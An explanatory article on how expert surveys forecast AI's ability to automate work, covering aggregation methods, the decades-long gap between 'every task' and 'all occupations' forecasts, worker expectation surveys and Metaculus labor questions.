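An alternative to the mean is the median, which takes the middle probability for each year. If five people gave retail sales a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95% chance of being fully automatable by 2043, the mean would be 42% and the median 20%. Neither number would describe the group well, since three people are doubtful, two are confident and nobody is near 42%.

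If the same five people give 10%, 60%, 85%, 99% and 100% by 2063, the mean is about 71% and the median is 85%, so the median is now above the mean. With linear interpolation between the two years, the mean reaches 50% in about 2049 and the median in about 2052.

Adamczewski found this crossover in the 2023 data for all four occupations, HLMI, and full automation of labor (FAOL). The median starts below the mean because a few people give high probabilities for early dates, which pulls the mean up, and ends above it because a few people give low probabilities even for late dates, which pulls the mean down. The median curve is therefore steeper and implies more confidence about the timing than the mean does.

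The average date also depends on the share of respondents given each framing. Grace and colleagues reasonably combined the two groups, because they knew of no clear guidance on which was more accurate. But if two-thirds of respondents had received the fixed-probabilities form, the published dates would have been earlier even if respondents' opinions were the same.

Averaging the dates themselves lets a few very late answers distort the result, because a date can be infinitely late but can't be earlier than now. Suppose that four people put even odds 7, 12, 17 and 37 years away and a fifth person answers "never". If "never" is counted as 100 million years, the average wait is about 20 million years. In the 2023 data, the plain average of the answers on when FAOL will have even odds is about 784,000 years. About three "never" answers among the roughly 380 people who got that form would be enough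 to produce that figure.

Averaging probabilities limits the effect of a "never" answer. The person who typed "never" contributes close to 0% for every year of interest, whether "never" stands for ten thousand years or 100 million. In the five-person example, that person keeps the combined curve from rising much above 80% but doesn't push the date out by millions of years. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the longest wait anyone else had given, and in 2023 they found that the exact value used for "never" didn't affect the results.

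Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, and the median of the probabilities gives the same result as the median of the dates. If most people give at least a 50% chance by 2040, then most people's 50% dates are 2040 or earlier. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. Hora and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that it holds under certain conditions.

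Hora and colleagues also showed that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. AI researchers probably meet neither condition. They read the same papers and watch the same product launches, and the two framings give such different dates that at least one group must be poorly calibrated.

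Some forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds instead (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). This gives more weight to very confident answers. Adamczewski gives the example of forecasts of 1% and 10%, which have an ordinary mean of 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

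That is an improvement only if the person who said 0.1% really knew something. The method fails in this survey anyway, because many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined answer zero unless someone else answered 100%. Capping the extreme answers first avoids this, but the choice of cap then determines the result. For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean gives about the same curve as this method does with answers capped at 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers that cap severe, because the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

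### What to publish instead of one year

Adamczewski rates each proposed change by how much it matters and how likely it is to be an improvement:

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual forecasts | High | Very high |
| Combine the questions on all tasks and all occupations | High | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High | Very low |
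| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal | High |

Adamczewski chose the median only because it gives the same answer for probabilities and dates, which is not an argument against using the mean. The choice changes the numbers a lot, including the dates, so there is good reason not to read much into a difference of a few years between two published forecasts.

Adamczewski advises more firmly against reducing the survey to an even-odds date. A summary should give at least two points on the curve, such as the years in which the median forecast reaches 20% and 80%, so readers can see how uncertain the timing is. It should also show how much respondents disagree. For retail sales in 2043, the middle half of the fixed-years answers ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ran from 10% to 98%.

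The shaded band around the combined curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. To draw it for the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues resampled their respondents 10,000 times and recorded how much the average moved. The band narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much as before. A band that covered 95% of individual curves would fill almost the whole chart. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves.

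Part of even that band's width comes from the wording of the question rather than from disagreement, because it includes people from both framings. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates unstable or undefined, rather than say the experts disagree.

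## Why all occupations are forecast decades later than all tasks

The combined 2023 forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks thus made a difference of 69 years, while asking for a percentage instead of a year moved the HLMI date by 17 years.

The survey team hadn't set out to forecast two separate events. AI Impacts explains that in 2016 it approached human-level AI in several ways, so that the result would not depend on the unknown biases of one question. The occupation questions were one of those ways, and they have produced much later dates in every wave:

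| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text of the journal paper. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the 2016 paper puts FAOL 122 years away in its results and 120 years away in its abstract.

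### The two questions side by side

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable", so that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply |
| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage | The same, for occupations |
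| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same instruction, with a reminder at the question about the last occupation |
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None |
| Questions about dates just before it | None | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |

Some of the wording should make forecasts for FAOL earlier than those for HLMI, because HLMI has to exist, while FAOL requires only that somebody could build the machines. The FAOL definition also refers to an occupation as "the task".

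### Why "every task" should cover every occupation

If HLMI has arrived, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A retail salesperson's job consists of tasks such as greeting customers, fetching sizes and taking payment. Deciding which to do next and remembering what the customer said five minutes ago are also tasks. The shop would therefore not need a person for any part of the job, and the same reasoning applies to surgeons and everyone else.

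FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, as AI Impacts points out. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks are not part of any paid job. So FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

The best candidate for an exception is the work of joining tasks together. Suppose a shop buys 24 machines, one for each task on O\*NET's list for retail salespersons, and each is cheaper than a person at its own task. A customer who asks about boots, tries on a pair and pays would deal with several machines, and each handover between them would add to the cost. A salesperson who does every task avoids those handovers, so the full set of machines could cost more than the person.

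That objection works only if "every task" means every item on a list. Serving a customer from greeting to payment is also a task, and under HLMI a machine can do it. Even if "every task" does mean a list of separate items, combining 24 machines into one is engineering work, which machines would also do better than people. This might take a few years, but it's hard to see why it would take seven decades.

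"Every task" includes work that nobody lists, such as when salespeople calm a restless queue or notice that a colleague needs help. The remaining possible exception is status, such as a surgeon's license to operate. A law that reserves surgery for humans would limit the use of machines, but respondents were told to ignore such limits.

Respondents' answers to another question in the 2023 survey also make a long delay seem odd. They were asked how likely machines were to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI, a higher bar than FAOL. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 60%.

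### The gap in the raw answers

The gap does not come from curve fitting or averaging. It is already there in the median answers that Adamczewski reports for 2023:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
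| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The top three rows come from the fixed-probabilities group and the rest from the fixed-years group, and the gap is large in both. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median even-odds date for HLMI was 20 years away, but only about 15% of respondents put the even-odds date for FAOL that early.

The 2016 medians had the same pattern, with a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of FAOL within 90. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. AI Impacts correctly calls this a factor of a thousand, whereas the 2023 ratio was 15. The 2016 ratio is sensitive to individual answers because only about 50 people gave the FAOL figure, and when most answers are close to zero, one person's choice between 0.01% and 0.1% can change the ratio tenfold.

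The size of the published gap depends on the statistics. The fixed-years group gave no answers about FAOL beyond 50 years (2073), so they contribute to a date of 2116 only through extensions of the fitted curves. For example, a gamma curve that closely matches this group's median answers (0%, 2% and 10%) reaches 50% only after about 160 years. The fixed-probabilities group, which was asked directly for the 50% date, gave a median of 70 years. The best measure of the gap without extrapolation is therefore the 50 years between this second group's medians for HLMI and FAOL.

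The 10% dates in the combined forecasts are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037, but people agree less about the near future than this gap suggests. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away. The combined date is much earlier because a minority who gave FAOL a high chance early on raised the average probability. In the fixed-years group, the average chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, six times the median.

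### What random assignment rules out

The survey software randomly assigned people to the HLMI or FAOL question, so the two groups should have had similar shares of optimists, senior researchers and people who studied in Asia. Because both groups answered in the same weeks, no news event can explain the difference. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since the gap was over 60 years in all three waves.

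Skipped questions cannot explain the gap either. No more than about 10% of people skipped any question in 2023, and losing that many answers could not move a median from 20 years to 70.

The HLMI and FAOL groups saw different nouns, different assumptions and different earlier questions, so random assignment can't show which of these differences made people answer differently. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

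### The missing assumption about science

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Perhaps the FAOL group allowed for wars or economic collapse and so gave later dates.

This is probably at most a small part of the answer. If the 2023 medians were one person's beliefs, and a disruption would stop automation completely, then going from a 30% chance within 20 years to 2% would require that person to think a major disruption in that period was about 93% likely. But the people who answered on FAOL had just answered on retail salespersons, also without the assumption, and the fixed-years group gave that job a median chance of 50% within 20 years. They would not have given that answer if they had expected such a disruption.

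### Thinking about particular jobs first

Before answering the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents estimate when four occupations, and one they think likely to be last, will be automatable. This could affect their FAOL answers in two ways. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. And someone who has just said that the last occupation will become automatable in 100 years cannot consistently say that all occupations will be automatable in 30.

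The 2016 medians fit the second idea well. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of reaching the last occupation in 100 years and FAOL in 90 years. FAOL can't come before the last occupation, so some people must have contradicted themselves, unless different people skipped the two questions. Still, the medians are close enough to suggest that many people carried over their previous answer. The two dates also moved by similar amounts between 2022 and 2023, when the fixed-probabilities group moved the last occupation about 32 years earlier and FAOL about 38 years earlier.

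Consistency with the last occupation cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appears for individual jobs that respondents dated before they were asked about the last occupation. In the 2023 combined forecast, the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can perform surgery.

A similar contradiction appears in questions that don't mention occupations. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that a machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050, three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. The gap is small and could be noise, but we would also expect it if people asked about "every task" picture ordinary tasks and don't search for the hardest one. If so, the occupation questions may have improved people's answers, and the HLMI date is too early. It's also possible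 that dwelling on hard cases makes people too pessimistic.

AI Impacts did not test the effect of question order in 2016. It reports that the HLMI question always appeared on its own, and that the occupation questions always appeared together in the same sequence. The 2022 questionnaire kept that sequence. The 2023 questionnaire changed the order and flow of some questions, but the FAOL question still came after the ones about named occupations.

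Toby Walsh's 2017 survey provides some evidence that going through a list of jobs is not enough to push forecasts into the next century. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* reports that respondents classified 70 occupations before they said when a computer could carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. Even the roboticists' median date, 2065, was close to the dates for HLMI.

The check is weak because Walsh's question set an easier standard. Respondents could ignore the hardest professions, and machines had to match only a typical human. The easier standard may have made the dates earlier by about as much as the list of jobs made them later. Walsh's respondents also classified the occupations without estimating dates for them, so they had no previous dates to stay consistent with.

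### What the word "occupation" suggests

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two more possible explanations, based on their experience testing the questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

Two results from the 2023 survey weigh against the first idea, though a question about "machine intelligence" may make people think of software. Respondents gave even odds that a machine would be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than they expected HLMI. And no manual trade was among their most common answers for the last occupation to be automated.

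The adoption explanation is harder to rule out. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and some respondents may have estimated when that would happen instead. AI Impacts shows that the 2016 questionnaire reminded respondents to ignore adoption when it asked about the last occupation, but not when it asked about FAOL. However, anyone thinking about adoption should have given late dates for all the occupations, and the date for a 50% chance of automating retail sales was 2035 or earlier. A respondent could have misread only the final question, but that would not explain the late date for surgeons.

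Some respondents may also have felt, despite the definition, that certain jobs will always need a human. The occupations they named as the last to be automated offer limited support for this. Healthcare, management and the arts were among the five most common answers, and a preference for humans could matter in each. But respondents named computing and science more often, and few people care whether a human wrote the database software they use.

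The word "occupation" probably doesn't produce late dates by itself. Earlier surveys asked about machines that could do "most human professions", and AI Impacts notes that surveys of this kind before 2016 had median dates between 2035 and 2050. The change from "most" to "all" may matter more than the change from "task" to "occupation", since one job that is hard to automate is enough to delay FAOL.

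### Two camps on FAOL

Respondents also split into two groups over whether FAOL will arrive by 2080 or 2100, but never split this way over HLMI. Adamczewski plotted the probability that each person's fitted curve gives for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave FAOL a very low chance. For 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%, with few in between.

A split among respondents makes the even-odds date unstable. If 48% of them are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened by 2100 and the others are nearly certain that it won't have, the average is about 48%. A few people changing sides can then move the date by decades, which may be why the FAOL date went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. A split also makes the dates for higher probabilities very late. When Adamczewski recalculated the forecasts with the original method, HLMI reached 80% in 2110 and FAOL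 reached 80% in 2843.

The split can't have created the gap, because the medians for HLMI and FAOL are also far apart, but it might be a clue to the cause. One group may have read the question as it was written and the other as a question about adoption, or one group may have been thinking of a particular job that is hard to automate. The two framings could also explain some of the split. The typical fixed-probabilities respondent thought FAOL more likely than not by 2100, while the typical fixed-years respondent gave it only a 10% chance by 2073. Separating Adamczewski's plots by framing would show how much of the disagreement remains.

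### Report both dates, combine them, or trust neither

Grace and colleagues disclose the disagreement by reporting both dates in the abstract of the journal paper, but other writers tend to report only one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

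Seven articles is a small sample, and there are innocent reasons to prefer HLMI. More than twice as many people answered that question, and it resembles those in earlier surveys. Even so, most readers see only the earlier date. Even Grace (2022), the survey's lead author, did this knowingly in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, giving an HLMI date as the first result and remarking that it "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL.

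Adamczewski prefers to combine the questions. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the answers to both questions can be pooled, just as Grace and colleagues already pool the two framings. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that both questions had equal weight, fitted flexible curves and took the median. The combined curve gives a 20% probability by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, used those dates to challenge people who expect superintelligence soon, and offered a $10,000 bet that it would not arrive by the end of 2028. One reader objected that at least a quarter of the experts put full automation by 2103 at 100%, which the reader found absurdly confident, and Grilo agreed. The objection may be partly unfair, because nobody asked the experts about 2103. If an expert put a 90% chance 30 years away,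 the curve fitted to their answers could easily round to 100% by 2103.

A more serious weakness of the combined curve is that it pools two groups that disagree strongly, yet is more confident than either group's published forecast. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the mean HLMI curve and nearly 800 for the mean FAOL curve. This is because Adamczewski uses the median, which is steeper than the mean. The three dates alone don't show that the middle half of the individual forecasts for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

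Equal weighting is also hard to justify, except on the grounds that nobody knows which question is better. The later FAOL date deserves more weight if HLMI respondents overlooked the hardest tasks. But if FAOL respondents were thinking of adoption rather than feasibility, their answers shouldn't be in the pool.

Answers to other questions in the 2023 survey slightly support the earlier date. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. At the same speed, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20. Grace and colleagues found a median of 19 years remaining, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But areas such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, so this is weak evidence about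 the hardest jobs.

It is also reasonable not to rely on either 2047 or 2116 as a prediction. Grace and colleagues accept that if small changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the average answer may be a poor guide. This is less of a reason to ignore the nearer forecasts for particular occupations, because respondents had a specific job to think about and their answers differed less between framings.

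### An experiment to find the cause

AI Impacts could separate most of the explanations by varying one thing at a time in a future wave:

| What to vary | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | Every task | Every occupation |
| Earlier questions | None | Four examples and one expected to be among the last, all tasks or all occupations to match the noun |
| Assumption that science continues | Included | Left out |

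The combinations give eight versions of the question, and the software would randomly assign one to each respondent. If the earlier questions cause the gap, people who first forecast dates for four tasks and a very hard one should give late dates for "every task", and people asked about "every occupation" without earlier questions should give early dates. If the choice between "task" and "occupation" causes the gap, the dates should depend on that word regardless of the earlier questions.

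Everyone should get the fixed-probabilities form, so that no date depends on extending a curve past the last year the survey asked about. The 2023 wave collected nearly 2,500 answers on HLMI and FAOL. With that many respondents, about 1,240 would see each version of the noun, and likewise for each of the other two changes. Judging by the precision of the comparison between 2022 and 2023, this would measure each effect to within about ten years, which is precise enough to explain a 50-year gap.

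Researchers could test the adoption idea by putting the reminder directly above the answer boxes for half of the respondents, and by asking people afterward what they had imagined. The 2016 questionnaire had optional questions about how people interpreted the wording and what they had considered, but only about one respondent in ten saw each one, which meant roughly ten people for the occupation questions.

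A separate group could answer both questions in random order, read the argument that FAOL can't come after HLMI, and then revise their dates if they wished. If most of them moved FAOL earlier, that would suggest the 2116 date was a product of the questions that preceded it. If they moved HLMI later, that would cast doubt on the HLMI date, which is the one most articles quote.

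## Surveys that ask what share of work AI could do

The dates for HLMI and FAOL both depend on the work that is hardest to automate. Some surveys avoid this by asking what percentage of the work people do machines could do by a given year. Respondents can then forecast the next five or ten years without deciding when machines could do all of it.

### A survey at three conferences

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey from the summer of 2018. The researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two AI conferences held in Stockholm, and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 203 responded and 164 finished, 45 of them from the Prague conference. The response rate was much higher than the AI Impacts survey has had, but these people had already agreed to take part.

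The questions were about "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do." A machine had to match a typical human at a task but didn't have to be cheaper, which was a weaker requirement than in the AI Impacts survey. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks already, and expected 40% in five years (2023) and 60% in ten (2028).

Answers covered the full range of possible percentages, even for 2018, when the survey was taken. People who disagree that much about the present probably understand the question differently. There is no agreed list of unique tasks, and counting each task once gives tuning a harpsichord the same weight as wiping a counter, which takes up millions of working hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the percentages have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting."

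### How much time the last few percent add

The same people also said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do half, 90% or 99% of human tasks. These are the medians:

| What AI could do | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, using many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, using many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, using one general system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
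| 99% of tasks, using many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, using one general system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

At even odds, respondents expected AI to take 15 years to go from being able to do 50% of tasks to 90%, and another 25 years to reach 99%. They were not asked about 100%. Requiring a single general system to do the tasks pushed the 90% forecast back by seven and a half years but did not change the 99% forecast, perhaps because respondents thought the hardest tasks would need a general system anyway.

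The slowdown looks less dramatic when measured by the share of work that only humans can do. That share falls from 50% to 10% between the 50% and 90% dates, halving about every six and a half years. Between the 90% and 99% dates, it halves about every seven and a half years. So the respondents expected AI to become able to do a nearly constant fraction of the remaining work each year.

The number of fully automatable occupations depends on how the remaining tasks are distributed. Suppose each of the roughly 800 occupations in O\*NET had 24 tasks of its own, as many as retail sales, for a total of about 19,000. If 90% of them were automatable, about 1,900 would remain, enough for every occupation to keep two, so there might be no fully automatable occupations. If 99% were automatable, about 190 would remain, and at least 600 occupations would have none left.

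If the remainder kept shrinking tenfold every 25 years, the last of those 190 tasks would fall in about 2125, close to the survey dates for FAOL of 2138 (2016 wave) and 2116 (2023 wave). The match is partly luck, because the projection extends a line through two points by more than half a century and the number of tasks is invented. But the calculation shows that forecasters can consistently expect machines to do most work within a few decades and still give a date in the next century for "all occupations".

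The comparison with HLMI is more awkward. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents who answered in the same fixed-probabilities form gave a median of 40 years for "every task", or 2056. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents put 99% of tasks at 2068, a later date even though the share of tasks was smaller and the standard easier. The samples differed, but the 2018 one included the Prague attendees, who expected AI to reach 90% and 99% of tasks in roughly half the time the others expected, so the gap would probably be wider without them. This contradiction supports the suspicion that people who read "every task" think of ordinary tasks and forget the unusual ones.

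Some features of the 2018 survey may have distorted the 99% date. Respondents always saw the percentages in ascending order, so someone who had just entered 10 and 25 years might have felt they had to enter a clearly larger number. But 15 people gave more than 5,000 years for 99% of tasks, while only five did so for half of tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took these answers to mean "never" and seem to have left them out of the analysis, which would make the 99% date slightly too early.

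### The 2018 forecast and the present

The forecast of 40% by 2023 came due three years ago, and a straight line between the medians for 2023 and 2028 gives 52% for 2026. Nobody has measured the true figure, but a survey of Claude users provides a rough comparison. For Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 9,700 users said what share of their own work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. A Chinese news item, IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), gives the distribution: 33% of users chose a band from 30% to 60% of tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and about 4% said nearly all. (Its headline has half of users saying that AI can do more than half of their work, which these bands don't support.)

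The median user's figure was therefore about 30%. The figure for all paid work is probably lower, because computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of the sample but only 4% of US employment, and physical jobs were under-represented. On this evidence, the 2018 respondents overestimated how quickly AI would become able to do people's work.

However, Claude users were judging products they had tried, whereas the 2018 question was about what was feasible. A lab might be able to automate a task that no product on sale can do. Users also counted the tasks in their own jobs, not every distinct task in the economy.

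Actual use is much lower. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports tracker estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of US work hours in May 2026 and saved 2.2%. These estimates measure adoption rather than the share of work AI could do.

### What "almost every task" changes

Like the AI Impacts survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when an event would happen, but they defined the event by a percentage of tasks. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, they contacted all 2,652 authors from two leading 2018 machine learning conferences and got usable forecasts from 289, mostly in the fall of 2019. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines, taken together, can outdo the median paid worker at "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% of them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this point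 by 2060.

Under this definition, machines don't have to be cheaper than people, and they can fail at nearly a tenth of tasks, so a few very hard ones don't matter. Both changes should make the forecast date earlier, but when Zhang and colleagues applied their own averaging method to the 2016 answers about "every task", they got 2058, two years earlier than their date for "almost all".

The 2019 survey also repeated the original "every task" question with 49 people who had taken part in 2016. Their even-odds date was 2076, 16 years after the date for "almost all". About four of those years may reflect who was in the group, because in 2016 the same 49 people had given a date of 2062, four years later than the full sample's. The other 12 or so could reflect the difference in wording, since "every task" includes the last tenth. The group is so small that its own move from 2062 to 2076 was not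 statistically significant.

Comparing separate surveys doesn't help much in estimating how much longer the last few percent of tasks would take. Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey gave even odds that AI could do 90% of tasks by 2043, 17 years earlier than the 2019 survey's date of 2060 for nearly the same threshold. The form of the question could explain the whole gap. Everyone in the 2018 survey named years for fixed probabilities, while only some of the 2019 respondents did, and Zhang and colleagues found that this form made the expected wait 57% shorter. The 2018 survey is the better guide because the same people gave dates for all the thresholds.

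### What people expect for their own jobs by 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. One question asked what percentage of the respondent's current work hours AI would be able to do by 2030. Employed US adults gave an average of 28% and staff an average of 75%, according to a Korean summary of the full report, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, reports that over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

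A share of hours is different from a share of tasks. If AI could do only the 12 quickest of a salesperson's 24 tasks, that might be 50% of the tasks but 20% of the hours. People may also disagree about what it means for AI to "do" work. An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked separately how much of a person's work would "involve Claude" in 12 months and how much of it they "could fully delegate to Claude". Someone who drafts every email with Claude and rewrites half of them would give very different answers to those questions.

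The two samples were recruited differently. According to PyTorchKR, the US adults came from an opt-in online panel run by the polling company Morning Consult, and the results were weighted to match the population. Half of them were asked about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 28% comes from only part of the sample. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff answered an internal poll that had no "don't know" option but let them skip questions.

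Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the labor market. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups also had similar views of what AI can do now. But 59% of staff said AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

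*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. The survey asked about *current* work, so an employee could expect AI to take over 80% of it and still expect to spend a full week checking what the AI did.

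Another likely reason for the gap is that the two groups do different jobs. US workers include cooks, roofers and nurses, and an AI company employs few of those. Even if half of US computer and mathematical workers expected AI to be able to do 80% of their work, they would add only two percentage points to the national figure, because they are 4% of the workforce. So software engineers inside and outside Anthropic could be giving the same answer, despite the contrast between 5% and "over half". Comparing people in the same occupation would show how much of the gap comes from working at the company.

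Anthropic also has an interest in the subject because it sells the technology. People who join an AI company probably already had high expectations of AI. It is less clear which answer would suit the company, since a high number is good advertising but may also alarm the public and regulators. According to the report, staff gave their own views, not the company's plans or official forecasts.

### Whether people judge their own jobs better

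Workers know what their jobs involve, but outsiders who study AI may know more about what it can do. Among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed, knowing the job well seems to lower estimates of the share of work AI could do, while knowing AI well seems to raise them. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year, and users who more often handed whole tasks to Claude gave higher ones. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment, context and reasoning about particular situations. The experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

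Neither pattern shows who is right. Experienced workers may see difficulties that newcomers miss, or they may be defending skills that took them 15 years to learn. Heavy delegators may have learned what AI can do by using it, or they may have been enthusiastic about it before they started.

Workers and outside raters broadly agree about which occupations are more exposed. The average share that users reported was higher in occupations where raters thought a language model could do more, though the workers' figures were lower overall. This gap may arise because raters working from a list of tasks overlook some complications, but the raters were also describing an upper limit.

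Workers seem to know much less about how fast this will change. Those in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase over the next 12 months as those in less exposed ones. Software engineers and construction managers, for example, gave similar answers. People were probably applying a general impression of AI progress to their own jobs, although AI may turn out to advance that evenly across occupations.

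Many workers also have little experience with AI on which to base an estimate. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. Expectations also vary a lot between places. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 60% of workers in the Gulf states thought AI could do half their job within three years, according to Dayanand's *GCC AI adoption hits 93% among frontline workers, BCG report finds*. Jobs there probably don't differ enough from American ones to explain the difference in expectations.

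The closest thing to a track record for insiders comes from businesses' predictions of their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares these predictions with firms' later use, based on a US Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the predicted rate. It took them a few years to predict adoption accurately, even though it should be easier to predict than feasibility because firms partly control it.

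No comparable test exists for workers' estimates of what AI could do. On present evidence, workers can probably judge which parts of a job are hard to hand over to AI, but are poor at predicting how soon AI will manage them. Anthropic could resurvey the same Claude users in 2027 to check their 12-month predictions, but that would only compare one opinion with another. A better test would be to give AI a random sample of the tasks they had rated and have other people in the same occupation grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had done the work.

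## Metaculus and other forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform, people predict the answers to public questions, can revise their forecasts at any time, and are scored once the outcome is clear. Survey respondents usually answer only once, and most of their answers will never be scored. In 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that anyone can join, became the main source of public forecasts about particular occupations. However, its questions are about how many people will work in an occupation rather than whether a machine could do the work.

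### From individual forecasts to a community forecast

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a whole probability distribution for a numerical one, such as the percentage change in software developers' employment. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of job forecasts that opened on April 20, 2026, the site combines these into a recency-weighted median, which is the middle forecast when newer forecasts count for more.

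Suppose five people put the chance of some event at 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The plain median is 20%. If the two highest forecasts are the newest and, for illustration, count double, the weighted median is 40%. Weighting by recency helps the community forecast respond to news, but it also lets a few active people move the forecast when a question has only a few dozen forecasters.

Metaculus scores forecasts so that, as with the Brier score, people do best by entering the probability they believe. Forecasters compete for leaderboard places and sometimes prizes, without betting anything. In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Traders use real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, and play money on Manifold.

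### Turning a claim into a question

Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding the outcome. "AI will wipe out programmers" is too vague to score because it doesn't specify who counts as a programmer, in which country, by when, or according to whom. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* covers the change in US employment from 2025 to 2027, 2030 or 2035. The answers will come from an annual survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a US government agency. If the Bureau redefines the occupation, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories.

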